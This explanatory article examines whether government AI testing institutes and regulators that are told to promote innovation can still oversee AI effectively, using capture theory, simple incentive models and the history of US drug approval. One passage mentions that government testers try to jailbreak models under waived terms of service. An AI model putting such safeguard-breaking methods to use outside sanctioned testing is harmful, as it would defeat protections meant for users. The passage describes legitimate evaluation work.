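# Innovation mandates in AI regulators and government AI safety institutes

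## What an innovation mandate is and which AI bodies have one

An innovation mandate is an instruction to a public body to support innovation, growth or competitiveness. It can appear in a statute, a minister's letter or the body's published mission. Several public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) have such a mandate alongside their work on AI's risks.

The UK bodies include the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, and three regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence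 (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In the European Union, the AI Office in Brussels and authorities in each member state apply the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

Like earlier mandates to promote an industry, these arrangements raise the question of whether the public can trust a body that must help AI grow to say when AI is dangerous.

### Promotion and protection

Promotion here means helping an industry grow, and protection means preventing or exposing the harm it does. A body with both tasks has a dual mandate. Such bodies existed long before AI. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise their regulators, gives the example of the US Bureau of Land Management. The bureau leases public land to private firms for oil and gas exploration and then regulates the same firms' production.

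CAISI's tasks combine protection and promotion. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June 2025, the department told the center to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also made the center industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. By March 2026, promotion came first, at least on paper. In a presentation to an advisory committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, listed the spread and adoption of AI through the US economy first among the center's five focus areas and the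 secure deployment of American AI fourth (NIST, 2026).

The two tasks conflict in only some decisions. If government testers find a security flaw before a model's release, the developer can fix it, which makes the public safer and gives customers more reason to buy. The tasks conflict when a warning would delay a release or put customers off a product already on sale. Officials then have to decide which task comes first, and their instructions often don't specify. Researchers call this latitude "priority goal ambiguity". The studies that Carrigan and Poole review associate it with poorer performance: employees lose focus and motivation, managers find it harder to choose and communicate priorities, and staff respond inconsistently to similar problems. The review also finds advantages in combining missions, chiefly that the two sides of an agency can share information and avoid duplicating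 work.

This kind of ambiguity is different from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Officials with a dual mandate may be trying in good faith to serve the public and still give growth more weight than most people would want, and an agency whose only task is protection can also be captured. An innovation mandate is therefore not evidence of capture on its own, although critics of dual mandates fear that it leads to capture.

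### How much legal force a mandate has

An innovation mandate has the most legal force as a primary objective, meaning that the legislature makes it one of the body's main purposes. Officials can then treat promoting innovation as a reason to act in its own right, within any safety limits the statute sets. For example, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to license its reactors, until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974.

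A secondary objective is an aim that a regulator must pursue only as far as its primary aims allow. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave one to Britain's main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. They must support the competitiveness and growth of the UK economy, but not at the expense of primary aims such as protecting consumers or keeping banks sound.

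A have-regard duty is weaker still. It legally requires a body to consider something when making decisions, but not to achieve it. For example, the growth duty in section 108 of the UK's Deregulation Act 2015 requires regulators within its scope to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. A firm could take a regulator to court for ignoring growth altogether, but it would have a much harder time challenging one that had considered growth and given it little weight.

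A strategic steer ranks below these statutory forms. It is a statement of the priorities the UK government wants an independent regulator to consider, and it does not bind decisions in individual cases. In May 2025, ministers used one to ask the CMA to put more emphasis on growth and investment.

A name or a mission statement has no legal force of its own. When the UK government renamed AISI in February 2025, it wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy", but this created no duty that a court could enforce. The newest American name, a clearer example, follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What’s In A Name?*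 (2026) that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. The six tasks on the center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

This ranking reflects what a court would enforce, which can differ a good deal from what officials feel bound to do. The CMA has its own board and statute, so it can consider a steer and still block a merger. AISI and CAISI are units inside government departments. If the minister in charge adds growth to an institute's mission, its staff have no statutory objective to cite in reply, and the minister has a large say over their budget and leadership. A mission statement may therefore change an institute's behaviour more than a have-regard duty changes a regulator's, even though it is the weakest instrument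 in law.

### Regulators and evaluation institutes

The bodies also differ in their power over companies. A regulator can fine a company or forbid it to do something, and the company must comply or go to court. Evaluation institutes, such as AISI and CAISI, are government bodies that test AI models and report on them but cannot block, fine or license anyone.

An institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before its release. The developer must give the testers access to the model and permission to attack it, since a company's terms of service normally forbid users to break its safeguards. CAISI gets both through voluntary memoranda of understanding. According to NIST, these give the center privileged access to models before and after deployment and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try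 to "jailbreak" a model (trick it into doing what its safeguards should prevent). The center shares the results confidentially with its partners to help improve safeguards and testing methods. A developer that disliked the center's conduct could presumably stop cooperating, so an institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers even if nobody has told it to promote them.

"Weaker oversight" means different things for regulators and institutes because they have different tools. A regulator's oversight weakens when it opens fewer cases, imposes lighter remedies or acts more slowly. An institute has no cases or remedies, so its oversight weakens when it runs fewer tests, examines fewer subjects, softens its findings or stops reporting them.

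Two of these signs are already visible, though neither is easy to interpret. The UK government narrowed AISI's range of subjects in February 2025, when it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This could still mean better protection against those risks if the institute moved its effort to them. In the US, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026) found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the center's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. The innovation mandate is one possible explanation, but the center also had no permanent director and a budget of only $10 million a year, and the administration had come to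 treat model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy.

Softened findings are the hardest to detect. If an institute tones down a report before publication, or tells only the developer about a serious finding, outsiders cannot see what it originally found. By contrast, anyone can compare a regulator's published fines from one year to the next, although a fall may mean that firms are behaving better.

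### The seven bodies compared

The British regulators' mandates come from general laws as well as from ministers. Ofcom's main statute, the Communications Act 2003, requires it to have regard to the desirability of encouraging investment and innovation. The government extended the growth duty to Ofcom in 2024, and the duty also covers the ICO. More specifically, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the ICO to have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition in its data protection work.

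The AI Act does not fit the ranking neatly. Its opening article gives the law several purposes without ranking them, including the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The Act also requires member states to promote innovation in a specific way, so considering it is not enough. Each must ensure that its authorities set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on agreed terms.

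| Body | Source of the innovation mandate | Legal force | Powers | Parent department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mission statement of February 2025 | None in statute; ministers direct the institute | Tests models with developers' cooperation, advises government, publishes research | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Secretary's statement of June 2025; published mission | None in statute; the Secretary directs the center | Tests models under voluntary agreements, writes voluntary guidelines, publishes findings | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
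| CMA (UK) | Strategic steer of May 2025 | Does not bind individual decisions | Blocks mergers, orders changes in markets, fines firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Independent; Department for Business and Trade is the sponsor |
| ICO (UK) | Growth duty; Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have-regard duties | Orders firms to stop using personal data, fines them up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Independent; DSIT is the sponsor |
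| Ofcom (UK) | Communications Act 2003; growth duty | Have-regard duties | Under the Online Safety Act 2023, fines services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue and can ask a court to restrict access to them | Independent; DSIT is the main sponsor |
| EU AI Office | Purposes of the AI Act | Part of a binding law, with no ranking of promotion against protection | Evaluates general-purpose models; through it the European Commission can order their restriction or withdrawal and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission |
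| National authorities under the AI Act | Duty to set up a regulatory sandbox | Binding | Inspect AI systems, order their withdrawal, fine firms up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the gravest breaches | Varies by member state |

A body can face pressure to promote AI from its parent department as well as from its own mandate. DSIT is responsible for AISI, and it also courts the companies whose models AISI tests. The UK government announced the institute's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, a leading AI developer, on using AI to help the economy grow. A different unit had negotiated the agreement, but it and AISI answered to the same minister.

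In the United States, the chain of command was shifting in late 2026. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the department. A month later, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. None of this depended on the wording of the center's mission, which had barely changed.

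People who study or run these bodies hold three broad views on how much an innovation mandate matters. The first is that promoting an industry weakens protection, because officials who answer for the industry's growth have reason to test less, act later and soften bad news. The second is that it strengthens protection, because a body that is useful to developers gains access, expertise and political support that a purely restrictive one would lack. The third is that the mandate matters less than legal powers, money and independence, because a body without them cannot restrain a powerful company, whatever its mission.

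## The case that promoting AI weakens the oversight of AI

An innovation mandate could weaken an AI body's oversight even if all its officials were honest and hard-working. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber argues that agencies with conflicting goals tend to neglect the ones that are hard to measure, even when their staff want the same things as the legislature. Politicians cannot watch officials constantly, so they judge them by visible results, and officials focus on producing those. Biber thinks this distortion may be at least as common as regulatory capture. Critics of innovation mandates can point to four ways in which AI bodies are exposed to either this distortion or capture.

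### Growth is visible and averted harm is not

When promotion works, people can see the results, often within a year, such as a company opening an office or announcing an investment. It is harder to show that protection has worked, because the result is the absence of harm. If AISI finds that a model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the fault before release, nobody can point to an attack that the fix prevented.

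Good figures on harm would only partly solve this, because officials would still have to show that their own work had reduced the harm. Biber gives the example of the US Forest Service, which can clean up the national forests it manages and still have a stream contaminated by a neighbouring landowner. Similarly, a fall in AI-assisted cyberattacks could come from better testing of models or from better defences at the companies that hackers target.

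The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) described this difficulty in *Bureaucracy*, his study of US government agencies. He joked that bureau chiefs at the State Department would have to go on welfare if their pay depended on proving that they had met their objectives, a passage which Rothstein (2008) quotes in *Holding Accountability to Account*. Rothstein adds that paying diplomats by the number of dinners they attend would probably produce more dinners and less attention to the national interest. Biber recounts that Wilson also found the problem at the FBI. The bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and other organised crime, partly because robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute.

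Complaints distort officials' priorities further. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) notes that people who gain from an official's mistake have no reason to report it. A guilty suspect, for example, doesn't complain that the police failed to arrest him. If superiors judge officials by the number of complaints, officials learn to avoid only the mistakes that people complain about. A developer whose dangerous model passes a test will stay quiet, but one whose release is delayed by a month may well complain to the minister.

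This asymmetry can also give regulators a reason to be cautious. A drug regulator that approves a harmful drug faces identifiable victims, while patients who would have benefited from a drug it delayed rarely know it. AI officials' exposure to the same pressure depends on how easily people can trace an injury to a product. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice leaves a record of the conversation, but a model that gives a hacker a little extra help may leave no evidence that investigators can find. The argument from visibility is therefore strongest for the rare or hard-to-trace harms that AISI and CAISI study.

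### Ministers reward what they can announce

According to Biber, politicians can reward or punish an agency through hostile hearings, changes to its budget or jurisdiction, and the removal of its political appointees. All of these take up politicians' time, so they have reason to act mainly where an agency's success or failure is obvious.

A minister can announce a new investment, but a warning about a model creates a problem because the government must either act on it or explain why it hasn't. Ministers also have reason to favour growth because an investment can arrive before the next election, while a disaster may happen after they have left office. When the UK government announced AISI's new name alongside its agreement with Anthropic, a critical finding about an Anthropic model would presumably have been unwelcome that week.

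Appointments can change an agency's behaviour quickly. Carrigan and Poole give an example from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against discrimination at work. The commission's litigation fell almost immediately after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, although the appointee's views clashed with the agency's culture, and it rose just as abruptly when he left. This supports the claim that officials respond to the people above them. It also suggests that a government can weaken enforcement through its choice of leaders, without giving the agency an innovation mandate.

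### Testers depend on developers

Scholars of regulatory capture argue that a few companies with a lot to lose will lobby harder than millions of people who each have a little to lose, so regulation drifts towards what the companies prefer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

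Capture could happen without anyone breaking a rule at an evaluation institute, which relies on developers for access to models. Staff could learn which requests and public criticisms strain the relationship with a developer and start to avoid them, and new colleagues could pick up the habit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture need not be corrupt.

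Industry can capture regulators intellectually as well as politically, according to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating large language models. A particular concern in the paper is that much of the debate about these models' risks takes place on social media, where popularity may determine whose expertise policymakers hear. An institute that recruits from AI companies could similarly absorb their view of which risks are serious, and would have trouble noticing because the people best qualified to disagree would have the same background.

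The prospect of later jobs also makes testers dependent on developers. Biber observes that government often pays much less than private firms in the same field, and that officials whose work is hard to measure struggle to prove its quality to their next employer. Much of an AI tester's work is confidential, so developers may be the only outsiders who know how good it is, and they are also among the tester's likeliest future employers. This gives an ambitious tester a reason to be discreet in public about the flaws they find. It doesn't necessarily make them lenient, since developers have good reason to hire people who test rigorously. To check whether testers behave this way, researchers would need records of where testers went next and what their reports said before they left.

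Evidence from other industries is a reason for caution about claims of capture. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, many commentators said that the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore regulator, had been lenient with oil companies because it relied on their fees. Carrigan and Poole point out that the fees came from leases that were not yet producing, so the agency would have collected more money by refusing permission to produce. They find little systematic evidence that industry fees lead to capture. Anyone who claims that an AI institute has been captured because it relies on companies for access should likewise show whether that dependence encourages leniency or strictness.

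*Law Proofing the Future* uses the risk of regulatory capture to warn against hasty AI legislation, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* uses it to oppose a central government regulator. In both arguments, capture can happen without any instruction to promote the industry, so critics of innovation mandates need to explain what a mandate adds to the risk. Their best answer is probably that it makes favours to developers harder to recognise. If an official's only task is protection, colleagues can see that going easy on a developer departs from the job. If the job also includes helping developers, the same decision can look like good work, and an auditor has no clear standard for objecting to it.

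### Criticising a product after promoting it

A body that has encouraged hospitals or businesses to adopt AI has staked some of its reputation on that advice. If it later finds a serious fault in the systems they bought, publishing the finding means admitting that the advice was wrong. Officials can delay that admission by asking for more evidence, or avoid it by never testing the systems.

Biber's main case study, the Forest Service, shows an agency avoiding inconvenient information. The service had focused on timber since its early years. Congress added wildlife and recreation to the service's goals in 1960, and in 1976 required it to maintain the diversity of plants and animals, but it kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests in the Pacific Northwest threatened species such as the spotted owl, but the service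 was slow to collect data on them. Steven Yaffee, whose history of the dispute Biber cites, attributed this to a "fundamental desire not to know more". Some of the service's planning software required a minimum amount of timber regardless of the effect on other resources. In 1991, Congress's auditors found that the service and the Bureau of Land Management regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring promised in their own plans.

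The case does not isolate the effect of having several goals. Biber says the service's behaviour probably had more causes than were needed to produce it, including pressure for timber from the White House and powerful members of Congress. Still, the failure to monitor is a useful warning for AI, because outsiders can criticise a weak report but would struggle to notice that an institute never ran a test.

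Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, raised a related concern when the UK government renamed AISI. She feared that AI systems would be declared fit for use before they were ready, after superficial checks in the name of security, and she called for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Her statement was about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the use of frontier models in defence. It did not mention growth, but her reasoning also applies to innovation mandates. A government that has already decided to use or promote a product has a reason to want test results that support the decision.

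### A model of divided effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled mathematically how rewarding one task affects effort on another. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect them to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator or safety institute, and it can be shown with a simpler cost function than theirs.

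Suppose officials put effort e₁ into promotion and e₂ into protection. Each unit of effort earns them a reward, w₁ for promotion and w₂ for protection, which could be a bigger budget or a minister's praise. Effort also has a cost:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder to supply than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes further work on the other harder, for example because both need the same few engineers. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

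Officials choose the efforts that give them the largest reward after subtracting the cost. At that point, the last unit of effort on each task costs exactly what it earns:

w₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

w₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

The first equation gives e₁ = w₁ − k·e₂. Substituting this into the second gives the effort on protection:

e₂ = (w₂ − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

This formula holds when both efforts are positive. In the table, the reward for protection stays at 1 while the reward for promotion rises.

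| Reward for promotion (w₁) | Protection effort if the tasks compete (k = 0.5) | Protection effort if the tasks help each other (k = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.60 |

The effect of raising the reward for promotion depends on whether promotion and protection compete or help each other. If they compete, officials stop protecting the public altogether once the reward for promotion is twice the reward for protection, even though nobody has cut the reward for protection or told them to stop. If they help each other, the same change increases protection. The numbers are only illustrative.

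In the first row for competing tasks, promotion earns no reward and the formula would give a negative promotion effort. The table sets that effort to zero instead, which makes protection effort 1. Protection effort stays at 1 until the reward for promotion passes 0.5, because below that level officials don't find promotion worth doing. A weak mandate, such as a have-regard duty that nobody enforces, might therefore change nothing.

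The officials' calculation does not include the benefit to the country. A government may be right that safer AI leads to more growth, but this doesn't help unless the two tasks are also compatible in the officials' own work. The formula can also understate the conflict. If a public warning lowers the investment figures ministers use to judge the body, officials lose part of their reward for promotion by doing their protective work well.

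### Professional pride and legal duties

One objection is that officials care about more than budgets and praise. A Law & Liberty essay on Wilson's book lists camaraderie, professional respect and agency norms among their motives. Many people presumably join AI safety institutes because they worry about the technology, and they would test models carefully even if no minister noticed.

In the model, pride in protecting the public works like an extra reward, p, for protection:

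e₂ = (w₂ + p − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

In the earlier example of competing tasks, k = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. Setting p = 0.5 raises protection effort from 0.67 to 1.33 when the reward for promotion is 1, and raises the reward at which protection stops from 2 to 3. Proud officials therefore protect the public better whenever the reward for promotion is below 3. But while they work on both tasks, each extra unit of that reward still reduces protection effort by two-thirds of a unit.

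Holmstrom and Milgrom account for such motives by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point and will do that much for a fixed wage, dividing their time however the employer asks. In one example, a builder can divide attention freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and being careful and helpful, which the customer can't. If the customer pays extra for punctuality, the builder gives no attention to being careful or helpful. Enjoying work in general does not keep any particular task from being neglected, so pride helps only if officials take pride in protection itself.

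The economists conclude that an employer who can't measure an important task should often weaken the rewards for tasks that compete with it. In the version above, suppose that k = 0.5, that the government can't measure protection, and that officials do some of it out of pride. As long as officials still do some protection, a government that values a unit of it at least twice as much as a unit of promotion gains nothing by rewarding promotion. Once the reward is high enough to stop protection altogether, though, raising it further increases promotion without reducing protection. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which favours splits such as the one Congress made in nuclear regulation in 1974.

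Pride can also change as staff come and go. Canton, in *Power of Incentives in Public Organizations When Employees Are Intrinsically Motivated*, models a workforce in which some people want to do what is best for society and others respond only to outside incentives. An innovation mandate could change that mix. Biber explains that agencies often rely on an appealing mission to attract people they can't pay well. An institute that starts to describe its mission as growth may therefore attract different applicants.

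Yet Biber's account gives some reason to expect AISI to resist, at least for a while. He argues that agencies often stay attached to their original mission after politicians add new ones. The Forest Service, for example, kept prioritising timber for decades. AISI began with safety and received its innovation mandate later, so the same attachment should favour safety. If Biber is right, critics should expect AISI's testing to weaken gradually as its early staff leave, and a good first year would not prove that the mandate is harmless.

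Unlike pride, a legal duty sets a minimum. Suppose the law requires a protection effort of at least 0.5, with k = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and no pride. The requirement makes no difference until the reward for promotion passes 1.25, after which it keeps protection at 0.5 however large that reward becomes. This is a real safeguard, but a court can enforce only what it can observe. A judge can tell whether a regulator considered a complaint or missed a deadline, but would find it much harder to tell how thoroughly its staff looked for a flaw. The Forest Service had a statutory duty to maintain wildlife diversity and still failed to collect the data that would have shown whether it was doing so. AISI and CAISI have no such statutory duty, so their protective work depends on what their staff care about and what ministers choose to reward.

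## The case that an innovation mandate makes oversight stronger

In the multitask model, rewarding officials for promoting innovation also increases protection if work on one task makes the other easier. Supporters of innovation mandates believe that AI oversight works this way. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said that "security and innovation go hand in hand" in the February 2025 speech announcing AISI's new name (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Supporters expect a growth task to help an overseer survive, learn more from developers and give the public confidence in AI. Some also expect it to stop officials from blocking useful products out of fear.

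### Surviving a change of government

A new government can close an institute it sees as its predecessor's project. The US AI Safety Institute faced this risk after the 2024 election because President Biden's administration had created it. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, thought its future was unclear. He argued in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that the new administration would need more AI experts in government whether it kept, rebranded or replaced the institute. The institute had only about ten research scientists at the time.

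In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It described CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and kept the evaluation of dangerous capabilities among its tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the result. In its press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, ARI president Brad Carson called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On this view, an institute with growth in its mission is better than none, and the innovation label let an administration that distrusted talk of AI safety keep a team of testers it might otherwise have dismissed.

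British experience suggests that the label isn't always necessary. A Conservative government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. That month, according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers promised legislation to give the institute "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI". They changed its name seven months later, and it still has no statute.

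The US institute also had wide support under its old name. In July 2024, 50 groups signed a letter asking senators to authorise it in law (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade body, included Amazon. SIIA, a software trade association, backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute. A 2026 bill of the same name would authorise CAISI instead (Office of Senator Young, 2026). Companies and campaigners evidently valued the testing under either name. Perhaps only the White House needed the name change, and a single case can't show whether it would have closed the institute without that change.

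An institute's survival does little for oversight if it stops doing oversight work. CIO Dive's coverage of CAISI's launch noted that proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about the agency's capacity. Carson himself said that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. Supporters of oversight may also start to defend it as good for growth. In 2025 Carson praised CAISI's attention to security vulnerabilities and risky models, but his statement for the 2026 bill was about "breakthrough AI research" and American leadership. That may be sensible lobbying, but an institute defended this way will find it harder to justify a finding that would slow growth.

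### Access to models and information

A developer knows things about its model that testers would struggle to discover, such as how it trained the model and where its staff found weaknesses. If admitting a flaw could bring a fine or delay a release, the company's lawyers will probably tell it to disclose only what the law requires. Admitting the flaw is less risky if the officials' job includes helping the company succeed, and the company may get expert help in return. Kyle offered this kind of reassurance in Munich, where he described AISI's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading AI companies and said its testing was "not a barrier to market access".

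American developers wanted a similar relationship. *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, by Paulo Carvão, quotes OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to remake the US institute as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government". Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, cautiously welcomed CAISI the day after its launch, partly because he expected it to work more closely with industry.

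The innovation mandate probably doesn't produce this access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. They had little to fear from it because, even before anyone told it to promote innovation, it could not fine them or block their products. The mandate might still persuade a more reluctant developer to grant access.

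A developer can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily, so testers have a reason to stay silent if the developer refuses to fix a dangerous flaw. Developers with the most to hide also have the least reason to volunteer. Publicity can reduce the problem, since shutting out government testers makes a company look as if it has something to hide, but only if people find out.

### Trust and adoption

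Kyle's main argument was economic. He said in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. Ten days later, he told Parliament that the prosperity the government hoped to get from AI was impossible "unless we can mitigate the risks" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* also counted the institute's leadership on safety among the "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of AI.

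In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) calls the choice between unregulated progress and a slowdown "a false choice". In his account, regulation gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Safer products lead people to keep using AI and to use it more, which attracts investment and pays for further safe innovation. A catastrophe would break this cycle because the public backlash could also deprive society of AI's benefits.

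An innovation mandate can also give a regulator reason to be strict with individual companies. If a developer releases a dangerous model and causes a backlash, its competitors suffer much of the harm. An official responsible for the growth of the whole industry therefore has more reason than the developer to prevent a reckless release.

But testing can only build trust directly if people learn the results. Kyle said in Munich that AISI would test models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but couldn't discuss them publicly. A hospital can't base its decision to buy a system on results it never sees. It may still benefit if the developer fixes a flaw, and over several years safer products could earn a better reputation. Until then, its confidence depends on what the institute or the minister says. Officials who get credit for adoption can also increase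 adoption by reassuring people, which is cheaper than testing and works just as well until something goes wrong.

Carvão's argument is about what a country can achieve, and it doesn't follow that one public body should pursue both aims. His view of CAISI shows the difference. A month after he cautiously welcomed it, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) wrote in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the change "should concern us". They had analysed the 10,068 public comments on the White House's plans for AI. By their count, 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with few restrictions, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. They wanted CAISI to give equal weight to public safety, national security and innovation.

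The phrase "false choice" can also support a very different policy agenda. The venture capital firm a16z, which favours light regulation, complains that debates in Washington present "a series of false choices" that pit innovation against safety. People who agree that the two are compatible may still disagree about which one officials should put first when they conflict.

### Two kinds of regulatory error

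Advocates of permissive technology policy make another argument while accepting that promotion and protection sometimes conflict. A regulator can err by allowing a dangerous product or by blocking a safe one. If it is held responsible only for harm, it has strong reason to avoid the first mistake and little reason to avoid the second.

Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week 2025*, warned that institutions preoccupied with avoiding risk can end up resisting innovation. He recalled that a government chatbot started speaking French in early trials, and asked how many people would have wanted to stop the project at that point. The economists Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that markets usually reward innovation too little, and that overly strong rules would make this worse and reduce experimentation with AI.

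A simple decision rule shows how both mistakes arise. Suppose an official can stop a release. The product is dangerous with probability p, in which case releasing it causes harm H. Otherwise it is safe, and blocking it loses benefit B. The official gives weight a to harm and weight b to lost benefit, so the two choices have these expected costs:

Release: a·p·H

Block: b·(1 − p)·B

The official blocks the product when releasing it has the higher expected cost, which happens when

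p > bB / (bB + aH)

Suppose the harm would be nine times the benefit, so B = 1 and H = 9, and a is still 1.

| Weight on lost benefit (b) | The official blocks above this chance of danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 2% | Blocks some products that are worth releasing |
| 1 | 10% | Minimises the total expected loss |
| 3 | 25% | Releases some products that are worth blocking |

If a product has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss to the public is 0.45 from releasing it and 0.95 from blocking it, but the official with b = 0.2 blocks it anyway. If the chance of danger is 20%, the expected loss is 1.8 from release and 0.8 from blocking, but the official with b = 3 allows the release. Even with equal weights, officials will sometimes block a safe product or release a dangerous one, because they know only the probability of danger.

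An official who gives no weight to lost benefits would block any product that might cause harm. An innovation mandate that raises this weight, b, from 0.2 to 1 therefore improves decisions, while one that raises it from 1 to 3 makes them worse. The case for a mandate depends on evidence that officials start out too cautious.

### Delay in US drug approval

The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before 1962, the agency had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required proof of effectiveness, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

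Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, he built a statistical model based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

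The estimate assumes that nothing else important changed after 1962. Thalidomide itself might have made companies more cautious, for example. A comparison with Britain, which had its own thalidomide victims, partly addresses this concern. American drug introductions fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to about half of it in 1966–71.

Peltzman estimated that the drugs that never appeared cost consumers $300–400 million a year in lost benefits, far more than they saved by avoiding useless drugs. Evaluations by the American Medical Association gave some support to the possibility that most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading of them cast doubt on the value of 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. But he calculated that patients had never wasted much money on such drugs. The article did not cover the law's effect on drug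 safety, although safety was the main reason for public alarm.

*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes how Congress and the FDA responded. The agency argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman replied that he was an economist, and that his case also rested on drugs companies had never developed.

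The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain with the United States and concluded, citing specific drugs, that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. One disputed drug was practolol, a heart drug that some patients with asthma tolerated better than the American alternative. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes.

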